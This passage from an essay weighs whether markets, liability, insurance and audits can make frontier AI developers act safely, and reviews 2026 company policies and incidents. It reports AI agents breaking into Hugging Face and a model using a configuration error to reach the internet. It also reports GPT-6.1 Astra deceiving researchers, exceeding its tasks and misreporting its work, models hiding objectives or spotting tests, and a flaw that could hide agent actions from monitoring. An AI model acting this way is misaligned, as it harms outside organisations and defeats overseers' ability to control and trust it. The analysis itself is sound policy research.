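4. It replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.
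5. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious failure of the safeguards.

These are OpenAI's own judgments, and the replay tested the safeguards mostly against kinds of failure that OpenAI already knew about. The company still found and reduced a real misalignment problem that its earlier tests had missed, which it could do because the errors were survivable and people were watching.

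OpenAI does not claim that trial and error will always work. It says that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that some future risks may be unacceptable despite the benefits. In such cases, it might restrict a model to trusted users or release only tools that the model had developed.

In Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025), Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objects that the post still favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. In the example with a 1% risk per release, a developer might have no such evidence before any of the 50 releases.

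Iterative deployment supports a cautious pace of release more than it supports relying on markets. A developer can choose to release a model in stages, as OpenAI did, but in that case OpenAI's employees learned from it before any customer was involved. A developer in a race also has reason to shorten the limited-release stage. A rule requiring all developers to complete that stage would remove the advantage of skipping it.

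### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI will change the world too quickly for people to learn from experience. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. A laboratory may suddenly find a better method, but companies then have to build products with it, and people have to change how they work.

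They point out that American factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use was estimated to take up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect adoption to be even slower in dangerous work. Their example is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

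AI Futures Project replies that this argument is based on the most cautious users. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis predictor, but one study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for an institution to approve it. This shows that people can start using a general-purpose chatbot in serious work well before their employers have tested it, though it does not show how much the doctors relied on the answers. The forum post *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology.

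If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, there will usually be time to find and correct mistakes. But they say that regulation, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical devices, often enforces the slow adoption of AI in dangerous work. An unregulated market might move faster and leave less time to learn from mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence for markets comes from self-driving cars. Waymo had a strong safety culture and became the leader in safety. The more aggressive Cruise was due to close in 2025, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause the difference in success. They also say Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, so the outcome was partly due to a regulator.

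They expect market forces to be the main reason companies keep AI under control, because badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be profitable. But they list industries, including mining, meatpacking and early aviation, in which companies competed by cutting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. They want regulation to fill the gaps that markets leave.

For catastrophic risks, Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they acknowledge that slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, since an attacker can cause harm without first reorganising a company. They would rather screen orders for synthetic DNA and help hospitals and power grids find flaws in their software than restrict who may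 have powerful AI. This approach is less restrictive than licensing and leaves developers mostly free, but it requires governments to pass laws, spend money and coordinate many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the American government's record on this as underwhelming, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to build resilience "uneven and largely untested".

Narayanan and Kapoor would also object to the assumption of a 1% risk. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show this. Suppose the risk per release is equally likely to be zero or 2%. The average risk for the first release is still 1%, but the chance of getting through 50 releases rises from 61% to 68%. This improvement is modest, so the objection matters much only if zero is far more likely than 2%, though it is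 a good reason to fund research into whether the risk is zero.

### Do small failures warn of large ones?

A more hopeful argument is that people would notice a dangerous AI early. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone asking a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took this too literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. This argument supports markets, since companies have commercial reasons to test a system on minor tasks first and reject it if it fails.

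Trial and error works only if a smaller version of the failure comes before the large one. A model that hid its aims until it had enough power would give no such warning. Narayanan and Kapoor take this possibility seriously but consider it an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's inner workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and install safeguards outside the model in case it deceives them anyway. OpenAI's internal incident gives their view some support, because a highly capable model misbehaved visibly while the company could still correct it. The incident is weaker evidence about a model that could recognise when people were watching.

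Someone also has to act on the warning. Suppose again that each release has a 1% risk of irrecoverable failure, that a warning would precede 90% of these failures, and that developers respond to 90% of warnings well enough to prevent the failure. The chance of getting through 50 releases without such a failure is then 91%. If pressure from rivals leads developers to respond to only half the warnings, the chance falls to 76%.

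Other developers can learn from a warning only if they hear about it. OpenAI published its findings voluntarily, but a company that fears embarrassment or wants to keep its lead has reason to stay silent about a near miss. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend early warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers.

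## What have AI companies done when safety and competition conflicted?

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic reported other cases in which models under test reached outside systems without permission. A free-market optimist would expect customers and investors to punish such failures and the companies to become more careful, while a critic would expect the companies to drop any precautions that put them at a disadvantage against rivals. The critic's prediction is easier to document, because two leading developers have safety policies that allow them to do this.

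### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI added a clause about competitors. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company says that it would first do four things:

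1. confirm that the risks had really changed
2. acknowledge the adjustment publicly
3. assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
4. keep its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably than the rival's

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

The third condition is weaker than it looks. Suppose a rival's filter stops 60% of requests for help with cyberattacks and OpenAI's stops 95%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 70% and still be more protective than the rival, although six times as many requests would get through. If attackers could already get the same help from the rival, the overall risk might hardly change, so the adjustment would pass. The next company could then use OpenAI's lower figure to justify lowering its own. The clause describes what OpenAI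 might do and isn't evidence that it has lowered any safeguard.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped a safety pledge. Under that pledge, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe.

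Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons for dropping its safety pause commitment, in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

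Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do safety research. Gan's model of a race between three companies gives some reason to doubt this, since the other two slow down when one nearly stops. The argument also depends heavily on how valuable the careful company's research is, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in rating its own highly.

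Under the new policy, Anthropic did not lower any of its existing precautions, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis that describes its initial reaction as rather negative. Anthropic added Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models, and a nonbinding roadmap of safety goals. It also promised to match a competitor's precautions if they are more effective and cost about the same. This is a limited race to the top, because the promise excludes precautions that would put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

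Whether Anthropic broke a promise is disputed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an employee's personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a different impression. A reader on the forum LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, says that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. The dispute matters beyond Anthropic's reputation, because a promise to go slowly restrains rivals only if they believe it. By July, Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of the policy.

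The evidence that competition has cut testing time is weaker. In April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. These reports are second-hand, and OpenAI was by then using automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews, so shorter reviews were not necessarily worse. But hurried tests have become riskier. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

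### How long the pauses lasted

Both companies also paused work they could have continued. In August 2026, OpenAI announced it had paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. At the end of that month, Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

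OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to end its September pause, and resumed training on 1 October. According to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, it first had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and cut off internet access. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

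The cost of the pauses is hard to estimate, but Anthropic's computing bills give a sense of scale. *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (The New Republic, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic has agreed to pay for $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade, most of which it cannot cancel. Spread evenly, that is about $130 million a day, so a two-week pause that left half the capacity idle would waste about $900 million. The pauses of 2026 probably cost less, because a developer can use the freed computers to serve customers or run safety tests.

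Losing ground to rivals could cost a company more than leaving its computers idle. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. An 11-day pause is about 6% of six months, so a company with similar sales could probably absorb it. A six-month pause would be much more serious if rivals kept releasing models. The pauses show that leading developers will give up weeks for safety. But the race models suggest that delays of months matter, and nobody has yet tested whether a company would voluntarily accept a delay that long.

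### The cancelled model and its replacement

In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its most capable model that had been planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond the tasks they gave it. OpenAI's own account, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), was milder. It said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

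The cancellation was a real sacrifice, since OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. But a free-market optimist can also claim it as a success for the market. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons not to sell it. The cancellation is much weaker evidence of what the company would do with a model that customers liked but that posed risks to people who weren't customers.

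The delay was also short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about two to seven weeks after it would have released the cancelled model. Meanwhile it had other products to sell, including GPT-6.1 Terra, which it had released by late October at half the price of its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

Terra had reached "Critical", the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds for dangerous cybersecurity skills. OpenAI's rules call for halting further development at that level until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. For Terra, OpenAI kept the safeguards it had designed for GPT-6 Astra. It also said that Terra was more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope and to admit its limitations, both of which customers want.

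GPT-6.2 is better evidence of restraint. OpenAI tightened the model's default limits on risky cybersecurity requests and acknowledged that this would block some legitimate research, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). It also said the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI was therefore willing to make its product worse for some paying customers to protect outsiders. But it also charged developers 20% less for the new Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, so most of them may still have found the overall offer more attractive.

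OpenAI released GPT-6.2 with some known faults. It failed to mention obstacles it had met in its work more often than GPT-6 Astra did, and in early tests it was worse at resisting attempts to get round its rules. GPT-6 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6.2 of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI adjusted the limits on what the models refuse and said it was investigating the omissions. It had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how that model reported on its work. OpenAI may have greatly reduced that fault since then, but a comparison with GPT-6 Astra cannot show by how much.

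Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several other companies also added safeguards to new models instead of withholding them, when tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The safeguards presumably cost money and annoyed some users, so adding them also counts against the simplest version of the critic's prediction, although all of these models still went on sale.

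### Did customers leave?

Reputation can make AI safer only if failures reduce sales. Anthropic published unusually detailed accounts in October, when it filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns of 'catastrophic threat to humanity'*. Growth then slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, when revenue reached $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) and Yeni Şafak. These figures imply that quarterly revenue rose by about $6.9 billion in the second quarter and $5.2 billion in the third.

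The summer's security incidents also happened in the third quarter, but they may not have caused the slowdown. Mowshowitz lists other explanations: users disliked several of Anthropic's recent models, one of its models had problems with data retention, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and demand may be lower at that time of year. Anthropic also cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, after OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July, so revenue could slow even if no customer left.

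Some customers did move to other models. Yeni Şafak reports figures from Vercel, a platform for software developers, where openly downloadable models handled 13% of text traffic in April and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Price is the obvious reason to switch, since an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. The traffic figures count text rather than customers, so a few heavy users could account for much of the change.

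The price of processing text with AI fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026, from $17 to 50 cents, according to the financial research firm Morningstar. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%. By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, this price competition weakens the incentive to protect a reputation. Yeni Şafak reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long, which weakens the incentive further.

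The clearest case of a customer leaving an AI company came after the company insisted on safety limits, rather than after a safety failure. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for every lawful purpose because it wanted to prohibit mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a risk to its supply chain. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

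Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, abandon them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Its revenue rose fourteenfold in the same half-year, so any such losses have so far been small compared with its other growth. Some customers may even have chosen Anthropic because of its stand, but how many is not clear from total revenue. The government also differs from an ordinary customer because it could use its official powers against a supplier as well as take its business elsewhere.

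Large private customers have some influence too. Two of them provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. The New Republic says they are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, though it names no source. Customers that large could insist on better testing, but they could equally insist on lower prices or earlier access to new models.

Organisations affected by the incidents had no such influence unless they were also customers. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

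### What investors did

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares opened 34% above the offer price of $83. They closed 17% above it, on a day when American share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

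The table compares this with earlier valuations. The two spring valuations come from Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO at $965 billion valuation* (2026), and the valuation at the offer price comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Valuation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI | $852 billion | Completed funding round |
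| Late May | Anthropic | $965 billion | Completed funding round |
| Mid-August | Anthropic | $2 trillion | Yeni Şafak, no source named |
| Late October | Anthropic | About $1.5 trillion | Yeni Şafak, no source named |
| 17 November | OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | Round in progress; Bloomberg, no source named |
| 18 November | Anthropic | About $1.5 trillion | Offer price |
| 19 November | Anthropic | About $1.75 trillion | Calculated from the closing price |

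Both companies were worth more in November than in the spring, despite the security incidents in between. Anthropic's highest valuation before the listing came weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The incidents may have lowered the valuations, but if so, other news more than made up for it.

Because airline shares traded every day, Mitchell and Maloney could measure the effect of a crash by comparing the airline's share price just before and just after it. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in July, and OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027. Now that Anthropic is listed, researchers will be able to test whether investors react to its next serious incident and whether they react differently when a rival is to blame.

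Investors who had doubts seem to have worried mostly about money. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes concern that spending on AI infrastructure and the growing debts used to fund it might not pay off. One analyst thought some buyers did not want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company.

New shareholders will have little direct control over how careful Anthropic is. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, a special class of shares lets the founders largely run the company indefinitely. This could protect their decisions from investor pressure, whether those decisions are cautious or reckless. The founders still have a strong interest in the share price. According to The Korea Times, Amodei, the chief executive, and his six co-founders own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price.

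### What the companies say about their own incentives

In its prospectus, Anthropic says that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Jay Ritter, a professor who studies stock listings, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies about to sell shares commonly list many risks. The length of the list therefore proves little, but some of the statements are specific enough to be useful. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic, which is well placed to know, acknowledges that its safety measures could make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that accept no such limits, which is the mechanism critics describe.

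The prospectus also supports the optimist. Anthropic warns that it might discover a model's new abilities only after release, and then have to withdraw, retrain or modify the model "at significant expense". That possible expense gives the company a reason to prevent such mistakes. But Anthropic also says that using AI in its own research may improve its models' abilities faster than it can develop safety measures for them. It could slow that research, but according to Mowshowitz, it also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not pursue self-improving AI.

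Executives have asked for help with this problem. In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the industry's leaders to slow the development of the most capable models. It followed a July letter by employees, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei's company is willing to let outside evaluators work inside it regardless of what its rivals do, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the company will take the other steps only if the whole industry does.

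On the day of the listing, Amodei seemed to promise more. He said that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. That is hard to reconcile with waiting for the rest of the industry. Perhaps he meant that Anthropic would delay a model that looked dangerous, but would not otherwise fall behind on purpose. If so, the promise depends on Anthropic recognising the danger, and the company admits in the same prospectus that some models have become better at concealing their objectives.

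OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules in September. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed with the calls to slow down. He implied that the industry as a whole did not need to, and cited Meta's decision to delay one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His view is close to the free-market position, since it relies on each company to hold back its own bad products. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this view well, but Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause, which the company blamed partly on its competitors, is harder to reconcile with it.

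Andreessen's story about bootleggers gives sceptics reason to suspect requests for regulation from companies that already lead the market, especially while prices are collapsing. But a rule that slowed only the most advanced models would hurt those companies. Open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI, a research institute cited by Yeni Şafak. If the leaders stopped for four months and the makers of open models did not, most of that lead could disappear. A request for regulation is therefore more suspicious if the rules would also bind smaller developers, although safety might sometimes be a good reason to include them.

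### Companies under government pressure

The companies faced legal and political pressure as well as market pressure. Laws on computer intrusion and damage already applied to them, and during 2026 they also faced official investigations and the prospect of new rules. Bengio and colleagues note that most risk management remains voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. Politicians also had electoral reasons to act. According to the Korea Times, public scepticism about data centres arguably contributed to large Democratic gains in the American midterm elections in November. A pause in training in August or September would have looked much the same whether the executive who ordered it was protecting customers, avoiding a lawsuit or trying to prevent a harsher law.

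Even the best evidence about the companies' incentives exists partly because of regulation. Anthropic disclosed its risks in a document that American law requires before a company can sell shares to the public. Publishing Anthropic's policy changes and OpenAI's safety reports was more voluntary, and each company had more control over what to include.

Government pressure did not always favour caution, either. The Department of War punished Anthropic for restricting how the military could use its models, and Anthropic named the lack of effective regulation as one reason for dropping its pledge to pause. The market alone therefore does not explain which precautions companies kept and which they gave up.

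Bennett and colleagues could compare garages that competed for drivers with garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles. No similar comparison group exists for frontier developers, because only a few companies train the most capable models, and they watch the same rivals and answer to many of the same governments.

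## Could liability, insurance and audits make market incentives work?

On a middle view, markets might handle AI risk if the law made developers bear the cost of the risks they create. This view departs from the claim that advanced AI will become safe without intervention, because somebody has to write and enforce the rules, but it still relies on prices and competition. Each developer would decide what to build and how to make it safe, and a firm that prevented harm cheaply would have lower costs than its rivals.

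In the earlier model of safety spending, such rules raise *L*, the loss that the firm counts. They can do this without prescribing how the firm spends its money, which answers much of Hayek's objection to central planning. Thierer already accepts courts that award damages. He would mostly dispute how large the damages should be, and whether developers should have to buy insurance or undergo audits before anyone gets hurt.

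Making AI companies liable changes little where their business customers already bear the harm. Tsoy extended the travel-agency model to make the provider liable for accidents and got similar results, presumably because the access fee adjusts to reflect who bears the cost. Outsiders have no contract that could adjust this way, so liability matters most for them.

### Negligence and strict liability

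Tort law lets injured people claim damages from whoever harmed them. In the United States, someone harmed by an AI system would generally have to prove that the developer was negligent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his 2024 proposal, that this would be extremely difficult. The victim would have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and there may be no known precaution for a poorly understood system. Courts do not count a decision not to build the system as a reasonable precaution.

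Weil would therefore apply strict liability, under which the developer pays for harm however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares AI developers to people who blast with dynamite or keep pet tigers. American courts already hold such people strictly liable, because their activities are uncommon and create a large risk to others even when everyone takes care. Weil thinks courts could treat training and releasing unpredictable AI systems the same way, or state legislatures could instruct them to. The requirement that the activity be uncommon may be an obstacle now that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, although very few companies train frontier models.

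The choice between negligence and strict liability affects whether a developer releases a product at all. Suppose a product would earn $300 million but, even after every reasonable precaution, would do $500 million of expected harm to outsiders. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing and releases it. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay the $500 million, so it has to find a better precaution or give up the product. But strict liability can also stop useful products. If outsiders also received $400 million of benefits they did not pay for, the release would leave the world $200 million better off, but the developer would still lose money.

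Liability could also slow a race between developers. In Gan's model, making each company count all the danger its research creates, instead of a third of it, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 33%, even though the companies would still compete for the prize. Perfect liability to rivals would have this effect, and liability to the public would strengthen it. A shared rule on speed does even better in the model, but it requires governments to control research directly.

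Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that it should mostly fill gaps until regulators set meaningful rules. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability addresses the core problem directly. Askell and colleagues note that there is also debate about whether combining liability with safety regulation is efficient.

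### Damages for near misses

Ordinary damages cannot deter the worst disasters, because a developer can lose no more than it owns and there may be no court left to hear the case. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victim's loss, before such a disaster happens. Courts would do this when an AI system caused a harm that the developer could pay for and that was closely related to a catastrophe nobody could pay for or insure.

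Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe, and its developer is worth $50 billion. If the catastrophe happened, $4.95 trillion would go unpaid, so the expected unpaid harm is $4.95 billion. Suppose the system also has a 20% chance of a near miss, in which it copies itself onto outside computers and does $100 million of damage before engineers stop it. To charge the developer for the expected unpaid harm after a near miss, a court would divide $4.95 billion by 20% and award the result, $24.75 billion, as punitive damages on top of the $100 million in compensation.

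Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and halves both risks. Without punitive damages, it would save the developer only $35 million in expected losses, so a firm that cared only about money would leave it out. With punitive damages, it would save the developer about $2.5 billion, the same as its value to the world.

This works only if near misses are fairly common. If the chance of one were 1% instead of 20%, the court would have to award $495 billion, almost ten times what the developer is worth. Weil accepts that his framework would not work very well if developers expected warnings to be rare. Holding several companies jointly liable would not help much, since he thinks it would increase the amount victims could recover less than tenfold.

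A developer might also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil therefore wants damages to depend on how much the most cost-effective precautions against the near miss also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If halving the chance of a near miss cut the chance of catastrophe by only 5%, the award in the example would fall to about $2.5 billion.

The hardest part for a court would be estimating the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen, whereas in an ordinary injury case it can examine the actual damage. If one expert put the risk at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the punitive damages would be $24.75 billion under the first estimate and about $250 million under the second. Experts on AI disagree about the risk by at least that much.

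American law is also an obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on a risk that never materialised. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is nearly 250 times the compensation. Weil believes courts have the power to make the changes he wants, but he thinks legislatures are more likely to make them.

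Under strict liability, victims would not have to show that the developer was careless, but they would still have to prove that its system caused the harm. Weil is fairly optimistic about this, because many AI harms, unlike those from greenhouse gases, should be traceable to a particular system. The break-in at Hugging Face, which was traced to OpenAI's agents, supports his view. If a person planned and carried out an attack, it would be much harder to prove that it would not have succeeded without a chatbot's advice.

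Court cases are also slow. If a case took three years and the developer released a model every three months, the verdict would arrive twelve models later. A legislature could help by announcing the rules before the first accident, so that developers expected to pay for harm and took precautions. But a later judgment is little deterrent to a company close to bankruptcy, or to a founder who believes that whoever wins the race will be beyond the reach of any court. To influence them, the law has to make them pay before an accident happens.

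### How insurance could price risk

Compulsory insurance would force executives who underrate a model's danger to convince an insurer with money at stake. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), an announcement of a talk by Weil, lists such insurance as part of his proposal, alongside strict liability and punitive damages. A developer could train or release a model only after buying a policy, and the required cover would rise with how dangerous the model's capabilities were. If no insurer would sell the developer a policy it could afford, it couldn't go ahead.

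Premiums would also reward precautions. If a developer had a 2% yearly chance of causing $1 billion of insured damage, an insurer would charge at least $20 million a year. A test that halved the risk would save the developer $10 million a year, whether or not an accident ever happened. Airlines already face a similar incentive. Mitchell and Maloney found that an airline's premiums rose after crashes that were its fault.

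An insurer has to know the risk to set the premium, and advanced AI has little record of losses. Suppose developers have released 50 powerful models without a disaster. If each release carried a 5.8% risk of disaster, a clean record would still occur one time in 20, so the record can't rule out either that risk or one near zero. For $1 billion of cover, the fair premium per release could be anywhere from almost nothing to $58 million. Charging for the worst case would drive away careful developers, and charging too little could bankrupt the insurer.

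Correlated losses are a bigger problem. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million through an AI system. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year and will almost never pay more than $140 million. But if all the businesses use the same model and one flaw hits them all at once, the insurer pays $10 billion in one year out of a hundred and nothing in the others. The average yearly payout is the same, but the insurer now needs $10 billion in reserve.

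Insurers have begun to limit their exposure to AI liability. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions then. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

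Other firms saw an opportunity to sell AI insurance. In 2025, the Canadian start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for businesses whose AI tools perform worse than they did when Armilla assessed them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, launched publicly the same year and combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. A free-market optimist would hope to see this, because nobody had to order these firms to measure the risk. But the firms' policies mainly suit ordinary errors by AI products, which are frequent enough to study and cause losses small enough for an insurer to pay.

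No insurer could cover a $5 trillion catastrophe, and one that promised to would go bankrupt along with the developer. A policy capped at $1 billion gives the insurer no reason to care about harm beyond that amount. The punitive damages Weil proposes could in principle solve this problem, because an insurer that had to pay them after a near miss would include the risk of catastrophe in its premiums. But some American states, including California and New York, do not allow insurance to cover punitive damages, so legislators would have to change that rule too.

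### Private regulators and the problem of lenient auditors

Insurers and courts both need reliable information about what developers do, and so do customers. Gillian Hadfield, one of Askell's co-authors, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that private companies should supply it by competing to regulate AI. Their "regulatory markets" would work roughly as follows:

1. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
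2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve those results.
3. Every AI developer covered by the scheme has to hire a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The regulators compete by developing cheaper and better ways of checking AI systems.
5. The government monitors the results and takes away the licences of regulators that fall short.

Specialist firms could pay higher salaries than a government agency and update their tests faster than a legislature could change a law, which would address two of Thierer's complaints about regulation. But a developer that can choose its regulator has a reason to choose a lenient one. Garages in New York also held government licences and faced inspections, yet they still seem to have become more lenient when they had more competitors.

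The government's power to withdraw licences is supposed to prevent this. It might work well for frequent harms, because officials can count the accidents each regulator's clients have. It would work badly for rare catastrophes, because a strict regulator and a lenient one would both have perfect records until the disaster. The government would have to judge their methods directly, which requires the technical knowledge that the scheme was meant to get from the private sector.

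A ban on paying auditors for favourable results helps, but an auditor paid the same fee for a bad report still wants the developer to hire it again next year. It would be better if someone other than the developer, such as a government agency or an insurer, chose the auditor. An insurer loses money if a lenient auditor approves a dangerous system, so it has a commercial reason to prefer a strict auditor, at least for losses within the policy limit.

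### What Illinois, New York and California require

Some American states have adopted parts of this approach. On 6 July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, with a comprehensive frontier AI safety law, and the three laws follow the same template. Large developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents.

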